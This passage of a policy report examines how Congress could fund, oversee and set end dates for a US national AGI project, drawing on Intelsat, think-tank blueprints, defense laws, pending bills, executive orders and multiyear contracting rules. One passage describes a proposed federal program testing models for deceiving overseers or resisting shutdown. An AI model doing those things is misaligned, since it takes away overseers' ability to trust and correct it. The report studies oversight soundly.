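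These agreements strongly favored the United States. The country began with 60.1 percent of the votes, and the rules prevented its share from ever falling below 50.5 percent. Fourteen kinds of important decision required another 12.5 percent on top of the US share, so the Americans had to win over at least some European governments. The United States promised to negotiate permanent terms later in return for quick agreement on these.

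Talks to replace Intelsat's interim agreements began in 1969, the text was ready in May 1971, and the permanent agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 percent and took management away from COMSAT, with a transition until 1979. Supporters of the duty to renegotiate therefore got what they wanted, but the interim terms had lasted almost nine years. Forethought notes that the American negotiators had set out to extend those terms for as long as possible.

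The 1964 agreements required countries to negotiate, but nothing in Forethought's account suggests that the agreements would have ended if the talks had failed. A duty to negotiate is weaker than a sunset clause because a country that likes the existing terms can keep them for longer by slowing the talks.

The draft AGI treaty copies this arrangement. It is explicitly interim, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI being developed or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived. Another Forethought paper, *AGI and World Government*, gives a reason for making the arrangements explicitly interim: if AI improved fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. But the draft has no rule for what happens if the deadline passes without an agreement, so nothing in it would end the project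 at that point.

Delay would probably help the United States more than it did in the 1960s. Everyone involved in Intelsat expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so US allies could hope to get better terms by waiting. Forethought acknowledges that American dominance in AI might grow instead, which would make the United States less willing to give up influence later. Five years after AGI, US allies might have little bargaining power left.

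The voting rules could further weaken the deadline. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, other founding members 15 percent, and countries that followed the project's rules another 10 percent. Other members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 percent, but companies would have no votes. Major decisions need a two-thirds majority, so the United States could block any of them. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, and could amend the treaty alone to remove the deadline. Forethought's summary of the plan would prevent this by also requiring agreement from two-thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty omits that requirement.

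Forethought's draft would also give the founding members physical controls. Leaders of every founding country, including Britain, would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centers, half of which would be outside the United States. If the technology allowed, each founding member would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds of the members would have to agree before anyone could use the full weights. The draft does not mention the United States Congress.

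Congress would still have some say. If the president submitted the agreement as a treaty, two-thirds of the senators voting would have to approve it. The members would also invest in proportion to their shares, so if the project needed $1 trillion, the American part would be $520 billion. That money would have to come from Congress, which could refuse or set conditions. One condition could be a sunset based on Forethought's double deadline, in which American funding would end a fixed time after AGI arrived or in a fixed year, whichever came sooner, unless Congress renewed it. Linking the expiry to AGI would suit a project with no known finishing date, though much would depend on who appointed the experts who declared that AGI had arrived.

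### Why do the authors leave Congress out?

One possible reason is that they were writing about something else. This fits Hastings-Woodhouse well. She writes about how to keep a powerful model under control and puts the danger of concentrated power outside the scope of her paper, though she urges others to take it seriously. It doesn't fit the Harrises, who spoke to dozens of congressional offices and to constitutional lawyers, and who devote a chapter to preventing abuse of power. Nor does it fit Forethought, which mainly wants to prevent one country from controlling superintelligence and sliding into dictatorship. Forethought relies on foreign governments to demand checks, because each would fear losing power to the others.

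Authors might also trust existing law to supply whatever they leave out. Hastings-Woodhouse does to some extent, since she calls inspectors general and the GAO a useful foundation. The Harrises, however, believe the checks and balances of American democracy would fail in the face of superintelligence. In any case, such trust could not explain the absence of an end date.

The texts show more evidence of a belief that oversight causes delay. The Harrises write that checks take time to develop and slow progress, and that secrecy will require the group in control to stay small. They ask for no-year money, which would put speed ahead of Congress's yearly control. But they argue that credible democratic oversight would help the United States win allies in a race with China, whose government could not offer the same. Hastings-Woodhouse welcomes delay if a model might be dangerous. Forethought lists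 bureaucracy among the drawbacks of an international project, but wants a lead large enough to allow pauses of several months.

Intelsat is one example of how long a project can wait for Congress. In 1961 the Defense Department preferred a privately owned satellite system, partly because it feared that legislation would take too long. President Kennedy announced the plan in May 1961, and Congress passed the law 15 months later, in August 1962. The system still covered the world by 1969, two years before the Soviet Union launched a rival. A 15-month delay might harm an AGI project much more. The Harrises warned in April 2025 that construction of a secure data center might have to begin within months.

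Opponents of a national project have less reason to draft terms for one. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, Tegmark (2024) calls a race to AGI a suicide race and wants the government to build more limited AI tools instead.

A better explanation for all three blueprints is that they focus mostly on decisions someone might have to make within hours, such as whether to stop a training run or shut down a data center. Congress is badly suited to such decisions, so it makes sense to give them to a board, a commander or a group of governments with off switches. Congress is better suited to deciding whether the project should continue at all, but only Forethought sets a date for anyone to reconsider the project's terms.

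## What have Congress and the White House written into AI laws, bills and orders?

No US law yet requires the government to build AGI. But Congress has told the Pentagon to prepare for it, and two senators have proposed a program to test AI systems and consider nationalizing AI development. Both measures set deadlines for reports to Congress and an end date for the work, which the commission and the think tanks mostly left out of their proposals. Without a new law, President Trump has started two national AI efforts that report to him, the Genesis Mission and the Super Intelligence Force.

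### The Pentagon's AGI committee

Congress passes a defense authorization act every year, so members often use it to pass AI provisions that might fail as separate bills. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025.

Section 1535 of that act creates an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the committee must write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must also forecast how the technology could reach that point, assess whether rival countries are pursuing AGI, and examine how well people could override the systems. The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee,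 which must meet at least quarterly.

The committee's strategy must estimate the money, staff and infrastructure that the Pentagon needs for advanced AI, and include measurable goals for budget decisions. The committee has no authority to build an AGI system, but officials who wanted an AGI project could use those figures to request one.

The deputy secretary must send the committee's findings to the congressional defense committees by January 31, 2027. These are the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers, which write the Pentagon's policy and budget. The main report must be unclassified, although it can have a classified annex. The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part, so members of other committees, such as science and judiciary, will be able to read it.

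Section 1535 provides no money for the committee, which should cost little because most of its members already work for the Pentagon. It also names no auditor, but GAO or the Pentagon's inspector general could examine the committee under their existing powers.

The committee's authority ends on December 31, 2027, eleven months after the report, so Congress has time to question the findings while the committee still exists. But section 1535 requires only one report. If the members concluded in March 2027 that AGI was much closer than they had thought, the law would not require them to tell Congress.

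The section also doesn't define AGI. According to Lawfare, an earlier version of the act defined it as systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks." The omission matters little in a law that creates a study committee, because none of its provisions depend on whether AGI has arrived. It would matter much more under a sunset based on Forethought's treaty, where the arrival of AGI would start a countdown to renewal.

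The same defense act set up two other temporary bodies. A team led by the Pentagon's chief AI officer must assess major AI systems by 2028, brief Congress and disband by 2030, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025). A task force that creates test environments for AI must end by January 2030, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534* (2025).

Congress set a longer term for the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative, which it created through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. Under the U.S. Code (2024), the initiative ends ten years after January 1, 2021. The law does not let anyone in the initiative direct an intelligence activity or change the classification of intelligence information. The initiative would therefore give Congress no control over a secret AGI program run by an intelligence agency, whether or not the initiative had an end date.

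### A testing program that could propose nationalization

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. Their bill would require the Energy Department to set up, within 90 days, a program to test the most powerful AI systems. It would cover any system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

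A company planning to sell a model above that threshold would have to join the program and, if the energy secretary asked, hand over the model's code, training data and weights. If it refused, it could not release the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million for each day of the violation. The department would offer classified tests for dangerous behavior, such as deceiving the people in charge or resisting shutdown, and give the company a report on the risks.

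The department would use the results to advise Congress. If artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise, officials would have to develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed people in most domains, work independently for long periods and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control. The bill would not authorize a takeover of any company, but a national AGI project could begin as one of the options the department develops.

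Choosing the Energy Department creates a conflict of interest. The Harrises consider it the most likely candidate to oversee a national AGI project, so its officials would be advising Congress on whether to nationalize an industry they might end up running. Having GAO review the department's evidence would reduce this problem, but the bill does not provide for that.

Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight of advanced AI. The plan would cover the test results, possible licensing rules, ways to monitor computing hardware, and any new agency or funding the government needed. The secretary would have to update the plan at least once a year. The bill does not specify which committees would receive it.

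The bill also does not authorize a specific sum, so the secretary would have to find the money in the department's existing budget or ask appropriators for it. Companies that disliked the tests could lobby to keep the program small, which would be easier than persuading Congress to repeal it.

One provision would give Congress unusually direct control. The secretary could propose a different definition of an advanced AI system, for example by raising the threshold to 10^27 operations, but the change would take effect only after a joint resolution approving it became law. Congress could similarly set a limit on an AGI project's computing power that the director could not raise without such a resolution, so the limit would stay in place if Congress delayed.

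The tests might not apply to a national project. The bill covers a "person" who develops an advanced system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. A federal agency that built a model only for military use could argue that it is not a "person" and that its model is not for use in commerce. If that argument held, Congress could nationalize AI development because of the department's test results, and the resulting project would be exempt from the tests. Congress could avoid this by naming federal agencies and their contractors in the definition of who is covered.

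The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This sunset would work against oversight, because the program is meant to restrain AI companies and inform Congress. A company that wanted to avoid the tests would only need enough allies in Congress to block renewal.

A June 2026 copy of Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists no action on the bill after September 29, 2025, when the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

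### Other bills in 2026

The draft Great American AI Act combines $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029 with a GAO review. The fixed period would give members a reason to reconsider the funding by 2029, and the review could give them independent evidence for that decision. Neither Section 1535 nor Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has an equivalent. But $300 million over three years would pay for only a tiny part of a national AGI project, so the draft is a better guide to how Congress might oversee a modest program than one of that size.

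Representative Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act*, dated July 22, 2026, would provide for federal oversight of the development and use of frontier AI in commerce. Like Hawley and Blumenthal, Obernolte proposes overseeing companies that build models, which is a different problem from overseeing a government that builds its own.

The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027 could still bring the government closer to a national AGI project. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Negotiators were still working on a joint text in late November (Defense Daily, *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*). Harrigan's proposed assessment of a Pentagon AGI project would take effect only if the final act included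 it.

If the act included Harrigan's amendment and became law on December 31, 2026, the first report would be due by June 29, 2027. The Futures Steering Committee would exist for another six months, so members could compare its forecasts with the Pentagon's assessment. The yearly reports required by the amendment would continue after the committee ended.

The House's intelligence authorization bill for fiscal year 2027 would ban hiding financial information about secret programs from congressional committees. This would help members track spending on a classified AGI project, although financial records alone would not show what a model could do.

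### What the president has started without a new law

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) requires the energy secretary to report to the president, through his science adviser and budget director, by November 2026 and every year after that. The order does not require a copy for Congress, name an auditor or set an end date.

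The mission depends on appropriations. Announced funding came to $293 million in March 2026, and agencies had committed more than $5 billion by July, though these commitments are not new appropriations from Congress. If the $5 billion came from several agencies' budgets, several appropriations subcommittees would each see only part of it, and members might have to add up the parts to learn what the mission cost. A single report to Congress listing every agency's contribution would fix this with little extra work.

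Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post on October 4, 2026. It will coordinate the federal government's work on AI and report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Five days earlier, Trump had ordered agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, so the force deals with AI in general. The new term does not change the wording of any statute.

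Trump's Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. If the 120 days began when Trump announced the force, the report is due on February 1, 2027, a day after the Pentagon committee's. Congress has a legal right to the Pentagon committee's report, but the White House might not share the force's report with Congress.

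One question for the force is whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around their safeguards. Such a law could warn the government early about trouble inside a private company. Its usefulness to Congress would depend on who received the notices.

Representative Lori Trahan objected that the force lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress. A future president could abolish the force without asking Congress. Authorization would also let Congress decide what the force reports and how long it lasts. Without it, members have to rely on hearings, requests for information and the budgets of the agencies whose officials take part.

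The Justice Department set up its own task force under a memorandum of October 13, 2026, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force will be the department's main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force, coordinate AI prosecutions and advise on legislation.

Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reports that in late November Trump directed federal contractors and subcontractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information about their work, and to coordinate with the White House on those requests. This made it harder for Congress to get information from companies without going through the White House. If companies did much of the work in a national AGI project, a committee that doubted the project director's account might ask a cloud company for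 information and get an answer that the White House helped prepare.

This directive came when relations between lawmakers and the Pentagon were poor. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, describes a year of public disagreements and frustration. When lawmakers and officials distrust each other, they can settle fewer matters informally, and lawmakers depend more on what the law entitles them to see.

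### The $46 billion request

The Trump administration has asked for far more money for AI than either of these efforts has received. Its defense budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The military could use this infrastructure for many purposes, and the request does not amount to an AGI project. But a government AGI project would need much of the same equipment, and spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $100 billion a year today, a little over twice the amount requested.

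The administration wanted Congress to approve the $46 billion through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending and tax changes by a simple majority. The money was part of a $350 billion package, separate from the yearly defense appropriation. Reconciliation would make the funding easier to pass, but it would also make it harder for Congress to attach conditions. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, a senator can object to a provision that does not change spending or revenue, and supporters then need 60 votes to keep it. A requirement to report dangerous AI capabilities to Congress would be easy to challenge under this rule.

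The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a 2025 reconciliation law, gave the Pentagon $152.4 billion. The Pentagon had obligated $148.5 billion (97.5 percent) of it by the end of September 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hurst*, leaving only $3.9 billion that Congress could still easily cancel. If the Pentagon obligated $46 billion for AI infrastructure at the same rate, only about $1.2 billion would remain unobligated after a little over a year.

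Not all of the 2025 money can be spent that quickly. One Pentagon technology office received $500 million that it could begin using only in fiscal year 2027 and planned to spend into fiscal year 2029. A former Army official, now at a defense contractor, said the reconciliation money was more flexible because Congress had not split it into the usual categories. In an AGI project, that flexibility could let managers move money from safety research to training without asking the appropriators.

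House and Senate appropriators object to funding defense through reconciliation. House appropriators called the strategy "risky and uncoordinated". The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that progress depends on steady yearly increases, and that "one-time infusions of cash alone" will not be enough. Appropriators also have an interest in protecting their own power, since reconciliation bypasses their yearly bills. Even so, a data center needs electricity, staff and replacement chips every year, so its funding would eventually have to come from the regular budget.

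The Senate committee's bill would move nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into regular appropriations. MeriTalk lists missile defense, autonomous systems and munitions among the priorities that would get yearly funding, but does not mention the AI infrastructure. In late November, Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the defense appropriations subcommittee, said Congress was out of time to pass a reconciliation bill. Coons, an opponent of the administration, had reason to be pessimistic, but Senate Republicans had also begun moving parts of the request elsewhere, so the $46 billion looked doubtful.

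### Do small bodies have stricter terms?

The table compares the laws, bills and orders with the clearest terms. The auditor column lists an auditor only if the measure names one, because GAO and existing inspectors general may have access anyway.

| Text | Status in late 2026 | Funding | Report and recipient | Auditor | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Steering Committee | Law since December 2025 | None of its own | One report to the congressional defense committees by January 31, 2027 | None | December 31, 2027 |
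| Hawley and Blumenthal's testing program | Bill, no action recorded after referral | No amount or period | Plan to Congress within 360 days, then yearly updates | None | Seven years after enactment |
| Genesis Mission | Executive order in force | Existing and future appropriations | Yearly report to the president | None | None |
| Super Intelligence Force | Active | None announced | Report to the president and chief of staff within 120 days | None announced | None announced |

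Small bodies for advice and testing often have end dates. Congress set them for the Futures Steering Committee, the model assessment team and the task force on test environments, and Hawley and Blumenthal would set one for their program. The Genesis Mission has far more money and no end date. The Super Intelligence Force is an exception among the small advisory groups, with no announced end date and no duty to report to Congress.

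The difference depends more on who wrote the terms than on the size of the program. Members of Congress wrote the texts with end dates, while the Genesis Mission and the force came from the president, who has little reason to limit his own programs or require reports to a rival branch. Congress has not written a law for a large AI building program, so these examples don't show whether it would be as strict with one. It might not get the chance to set detailed terms, because the administration requested the $46 billion through a procedure that makes such terms hard to include.

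Congress also risks less by closing a small body. If the Futures Steering Committee expires, its members return to their other duties at the Pentagon. Closing an AGI project could leave half-finished data centers, companies with canceled contracts and a model that still needs guarding. Congress might therefore avoid setting an end date, or might rely on yearly appropriations for another chance to stop the project.

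The existing end dates could leave Congress with less advice when it needs more. The Futures Steering Committee closes at the end of 2027, the other two Pentagon bodies by 2030, and the National AI Initiative at the start of 2031. If Forethought is right about a $1 trillion training run by the end of the decade, Congress would have to decide whether to pay for it while the last of these bodies were closing.

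## How does multiyear funding work, and what control does Congress give up?

The commission asked Congress for broad authority to sign multiyear contracts, while the Harrises wanted money with no expiry date. Both would make an AGI project's future more stable, but they affect Congress differently. Contracts and funding can last for different lengths of time. A project can have a five-year contract but still need Congress to vote on its money every year, or have five years of money but sign a new contract every month.

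### Contracts, money and promises of money

The Congressional Research Service's *Multiyear Procurement (MYP) and Block Buy Contracting in Defense Acquisition* (2025) explains multiyear contracts using the example of a program to buy 20 aircraft over five years. Under annual contracting, the Pentagon signs a contract for four aircraft each year, after Congress has funded them. Under a multiyear contract, it signs once for all 20 and then asks Congress for the money year by year.

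A multiyear appropriation is money that an agency can commit over more than one year. In defense bills, operations money is usually available for one year, research money for two and procurement money for three. Once that period ends, the agency can still pay bills on its existing commitments but can't make new ones. No-year money has no deadline for new commitments.

These periods can leave a program with money after Congress stops supporting it. In the early 1970s, GAO noted that the military had considerable "pipeline" authority to make commitments, mainly from construction, procurement and research appropriations. If the Pentagon ran an AGI project on research money from fiscal year 2028, and Congress refused to provide any more for 2029, the Pentagon could keep using the remaining money to sign contracts for the project until September 2029.

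An advance appropriation is money that Congress approves now but an agency cannot use until a later year. The Congressional Research Service describes it as a locked-in way to fund a program by installments. If Congress approved installments in 2027 that ran through 2031, a later Congress could stop them only by repealing them.

The Antideficiency Act generally bars officials from signing contracts before Congress has appropriated the money. A multiyear contract can comply because the government commits only to the first year and makes the rest depend on later appropriations. Congress can also let an agency commit money that Congress has not yet appropriated. The National Constitution Center considers this constitutional as long as the agency pays nothing until Congress appropriates the money. The commission's request could cover either arrangement. If it meant permission to commit money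 in advance, later Congresses would have little choice but to fund those commitments.

### What the Pentagon must show

Section 3501 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Multiyear contracts*, sets the Pentagon's permanent rules for multiyear contracts to buy property, which can last up to five years. The Pentagon must expect a contract to save money or to give the defense industry stability that annual contracts can't provide. It must also expect its needs to stay about the same and use realistic cost estimates. The property's design must be stable, without excessive technical risk.

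Congress has relaxed the savings test over time. Until 2015, the law required "substantial" savings. Congress changed the word to "significant" that year, and the negotiators explained that savings above $250 million could qualify even if they came to less than 10 percent. Congress later approved multiyear contracts for munitions, but the Pentagon didn't fully use them because the projected savings were too small. In December 2023, Congress therefore added industrial stability as an alternative. Since December 2025, the law has required only "savings".

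Contracts worth more than $500 million face more conditions. Congress must approve each one twice, in an appropriations act and in another law, usually the yearly defense authorization act. The price must be fixed, and the company must already have delivered enough finished items to show that the cost estimate is realistic.

A contract may also include a cancellation ceiling, the most the government would owe the company for ending it early. If the ceiling is above $100 million, the agency must notify the congressional defense committees and wait 30 days before signing. If the budget doesn't cover the ceiling, the agency must explain the gap and assess the financial risk. The Pentagon must also give the committees 10 days' notice before it terminates a multiyear contract.

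An Energy Department project would fall under the U.S. Code's *Multiyear contracts* provision for civilian agencies, in title 41, which also sets a five-year limit. But the agency must have money for either the whole contract or its first year plus the estimated cost of termination. The Energy Department would therefore have to set aside money for termination at the start, while the Pentagon could leave that cost for a later Congress to fund.

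### Could training a frontier model qualify?

The requirement for a stable design would be the main obstacle. The Congressional Research Service says the Pentagon generally meets it by building and testing at least a few items and finding that the design needs no substantial changes. Nobody has built AGI to a settled design. A large training run is partly a test of whether a design works, and its result may change the plan for the next run.

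The equipment is easier to fit into the rules than the research. The table applies some of the main conditions to both.

| Condition | Buying chips and servers | Training a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Savings or industrial stability | Plausible for bulk orders | Hard to estimate without comparable past contracts |
| Stable need | Only if the project could forecast its demand | Unlikely, because each result could change the next step |
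| Stable design | Probably, for one generation of chips | No |
| Fixed price | Yes | Difficult for open-ended research |
| Enough finished items to check the cost | Yes, for chips already in production | No, for the first AGI system |

Even a five-year contract for chips could become a problem, since the project would want newer ones. Congress has already addressed a similar problem with missiles. According to Briefing Papers' *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, the Pentagon can add certain upgraded components under some multiyear munitions contracts if it briefs the defense committees at least 180 days beforehand. An AGI project could use the same rule, though its managers would probably find 180 days a long wait.

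If a company trained an AI model in its own data center, the training might not count as a purchase of property. A parallel provision in the U.S. Code, *Multiyear Contracts*, allows five-year contracts for certain services, such as running bases, maintaining complex equipment and teaching people special skills. Training an AI model doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

The defense secretary can certify a multiyear contract that doesn't meet some of the conditions if "exceptional circumstances" make it the best choice for the Pentagon. But the secretary must explain why, and a contract above $500 million still needs Congress's specific approval. An agency might also avoid section 3501 by using other transactions, which are federal agreements exempt from most procurement rules.

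Congress has a better precedent for a first-of-its-kind system. In 1997, it let the Navy sign one contract for the first four Virginia-class submarines, even though the Navy had not begun building the first and so could not show that the design was stable. Block buy contracting, as this arrangement was later called, has no permanent statute and therefore no fixed criteria, and a contract can last longer than five years. Congress could likewise approve a single contract for one secure data center or a planned series of training runs.

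In 1997, however, Congress knew which submarines it was approving. To give an AGI project "broad" authority, Congress would probably have to waive the requirements for a stable design and finished items. It might also drop the requirement that it approve each large contract. That would matter more, because the committees would lose their best chance to see the cancellation terms and demand changes before those terms bound the government.

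Congress still requires this approval even as it promotes longer contracts. Section 804 of the 2026 defense act tells the Pentagon to ask Congress for multiyear authority for major weapons it plans to produce at full rate for at least five years. *Key Elements of the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (Vallone, Wills and colleagues, 2026) describes this as making multiyear procurement the default and warns of friction with appropriators.

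### What would it cost to stop a $100 billion project?

In this invented example, the Frontier Computing Program plans to spend $100 billion over five years, or $20 billion a year. After two years it has spent $40 billion, and a majority in Congress wants to end it.

Under annual contracts, the program has signed for only two years of work, and both are complete. Congress leaves the third year's $20 billion out of the spending bill. Ending the program costs nothing extra in this example, although real annual contracts can include cancellation payments, and closing the sites would cost money. Opponents wouldn't need a separate vote to end the program. A majority in either chamber could refuse to pass a bill that funded it, if they were willing to risk a fight over the rest of the budget.

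Now suppose the program had signed a five-year contract with a falling cancellation ceiling. The company spends heavily on buildings and equipment at the start, expecting to recover the money over five years. The government would owe up to $20 billion if it canceled after the first year, $15 billion after the second, $10 billion after the third and $5 billion after the fourth. If it canceled after the second year, it would have paid as much as $55 billion for $40 billion of work.

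Congress could still end this contract by refusing to fund the third year. But unless the agency had set the money aside, Congress might then have to approve a large payment to the company and get nothing for it. If Congress refused, the company could sue and might still be paid. The government has a permanent fund, created in 1956, that pays court judgments without another vote in Congress, as Just Security's *The Constitution’s Forgotten Term Limit on Military Power* explains.

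If Congress had instead voted for the whole $100 billion at the start, with no expiry date, the cost of ending the program would depend on its contracts. If the director had signed contracts for one year at a time, $60 billion would be uncommitted after two years, and Congress could cancel all of it without penalty. If the director had signed the five-year contract, the government would owe the company up to $15 billion.

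In both cases, Congress would have to pass a law to take the money back, and the president could veto it. If the two chambers disagreed, the program would keep its $60 billion. A director who expected Congress to try to take money back would have a reason to sign contracts quickly. The Pentagon committed 97.5 percent of its 2025 reconciliation money in a little over a year. If the program did the same, only $2.5 billion of its $100 billion would be uncommitted, and Congress could recover more only by ending contracts.

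| Arrangement | Extra cost of ending after year two | Spending avoided | Vote needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual contracts, yearly money | None | $60 billion | None, if Congress leaves out the third year's money |
| Five-year contract, yearly money | Up to $15 billion | At least $45 billion | Possibly one to pay the company, after leaving out the third year's money |
| $100 billion at once, no expiry | Nothing to $15 billion, depending on the contracts | $45 billion to $60 billion | A new law, which the president could veto |

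The cancellation payment makes it more expensive to change course under a five-year contract. No-year money makes it politically harder, because Congress would have to pass a new law to take the money back, and the president could veto it. A project could have both protections. Congress would also have to pass a new law to cancel advance appropriations, but the program couldn't commit an installment before its year arrived unless Congress had separately allowed it to. A director who rushed to sign contracts would therefore have less money to commit than with no-year money.

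### Are the savings worth it?

Supporters of long commitments have a reasonable case, because data centers and power supplies take years to build. A company that expects only one year of work may not hire the staff or build the factory that would make the work cheaper. Multiyear contracts also let a supplier make several years' worth of parts in one batch. The Senate Armed Services Committee argued in 2023 that such contracts give industry a "clear demand signal" even if the savings are modest. Congress has begun to apply the same thinking to buildings, authorizing multiyear contracts for certain military construction projects in the 2026 defense act, according to ENR's *What the FY 2026 NDAA Changes for Contractors* (2025).

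The evidence on savings from multiyear procurement is weaker. The Congressional Research Service found that estimates for proposed programs ranged from less than 5 percent to more than 15 percent, with many between 5 and 10 percent. The Pentagon's own cost assessment office estimated that four aircraft programs saved 2 to 8 percent, but nobody can observe what the same aircraft would have cost under annual contracts. GAO reported in 2008 that the Pentagon had done little to check whether programs achieved their expected savings, even though Congress had approved multiyear procurement for about 140 programs over the previous 25 years.

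On a $100 billion project, savings of 5 percent would be $5 billion. Suppose the government gets these savings only if the contract runs to the end, and pays $15 billion if Congress cancels after year two. The contract then breaks even at a 25 percent chance of cancellation, since three-quarters of $5 billion equals one-quarter of $15 billion. The break-even chance falls to about 12 percent if the savings are 2 percent, and rises to about 35 percent if they are 8 percent.

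The Navy can be fairly confident that Congress won't cancel an order for another destroyer of a familiar type. An AGI project is a much riskier commitment, because it could fail, lose its purpose if a company built AGI first, or produce a model too dangerous to develop further. The estimated savings from multiyear funding are also based on experience with aircraft and other products made repeatedly, so they may be too high for research.

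AI companies may not need much government encouragement to invest, either. The largest cloud companies were already planning to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in 2026, mostly without a federal promise to buy anything. A long contract is easier to justify for something only the government wants, such as a data center built to resist foreign spies. Congress could offer a multiyear contract for that site and still fund computing time and training runs annually.

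This division would also limit a problem the Congressional Research Service notes in the defense budget. When multiyear contracts protect part of a budget, cuts fall more heavily on the rest. In an AGI project, the protected part would probably be chips and data centers. If Congress wanted to save money after two years, the safety researchers and outside testers on yearly funding would be the easiest to cut.

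The yearly vote lets Congress keep programs as well as stop them. In early 2026, it funded further work on the E-7A, a radar aircraft, although the Air Force had asked to cancel it, according to Forecast International's *Analyzing the Final FY26 Defense Appropriations Bill* (2026). In the same bill, lawmakers asked for more detail on how the Pentagon would spend billions of dollars they had already given it through reconciliation. They would have had more leverage before providing the money.

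### Why doesn't the Constitution's two-year limit apply?

The Constitution lets Congress raise and support armies but limits each appropriation for that purpose to two years. The framers feared that a government could use a permanent army against its own people, so they made each new Congress decide whether to keep paying for one. They set no such limit for the navy.

The Army Clause limits army appropriations to two years, but government lawyers have read it narrowly since 1904, when the Army wanted to pay patent royalties on guns for longer. The solicitor general concluded that the limit covered raising and supporting armies in a strict sense, and did not cover their equipment. In 1948, the attorney general relied on this opinion to allow longer appropriations for aircraft. Chips, data centers and AI models would presumably count as equipment too, so under this reading Congress could fund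 them for five years in an Army AGI project. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army Clause, Part 3* (2024) notes that the Supreme Court has not ruled on this interpretation.

Just Security's April 2026 article argues that the 1904 opinion was wrong because early Congresses paid for soldiers, cannons, clothing and horses together in short-term laws, and dictionaries of the time defined "support" broadly enough to include supplying what someone needed. The article also criticizes the 2025 reconciliation law, which it says provided $156 billion in four-year military funding. It estimates that applying the two-year limit to equipment would cost at most about $20.3 billion a year, or 2.4 percent of defense spending, because companies would charge more for the risk of losing their funding. The article advocates the change, so its estimate needs independent checking.

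If AI systems took over more of soldiers' work, the current reading would exempt more military spending from the two-year limit. Congress would still have to vote on soldiers' pay every two years, but it could fund the systems that replaced soldiers for any length of time.

Congress can set a two-year limit itself without waiting for a court to decide the matter. During the 1941 debate over Lend-Lease, the program that supplied American allies in the Second World War, Republicans objected that its funding violated the clause and won an amendment that put a two-year limit on the relevant provisions. A member worried about an AGI project could propose the same limit, whichever department ran it.

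### Starting a project with money meant for something else

An AGI project might begin before Congress votes for one, because the Pentagon can move some of the money it already has. A transfer moves money from one appropriation account to another, while reprogramming moves it within an account (McGarry 2020, *DOD Transfer and Reprogramming Authorities*). Congress limits both. Under the Pentagon's main transfer powers, the money must go to a higher-priority item and meet an unforeseen military need (Congressional Research Service 2020). A sudden Chinese advance in AI could create such a need.

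Starting a new program ordinarily requires prior approval from the chairs and senior minority members of the Armed Services and Appropriations committees in both chambers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. These eight people could therefore approve the start of an AGI project without a vote by the full House or Senate.

The Pentagon can move amounts below a set threshold without asking Congress. The basic threshold was $15 million in 2024, which wouldn't buy much computing power for a frontier model. The rules for fiscal year 2026 apply the threshold to the total moved into or out of each budget line, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee, so officials can't avoid it by splitting up a large move.

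These controls may be weaker than they look. The Congressional Research Service (2024) asked whether the Pentagon considers the prior approval requirements legally binding. In fiscal year 2020, the Pentagon moved $3.8 billion to pay for barriers on the Mexican border. It recorded the transfers under a label it had not used for at least 20 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Transfer and Reprogramming Authorities*.

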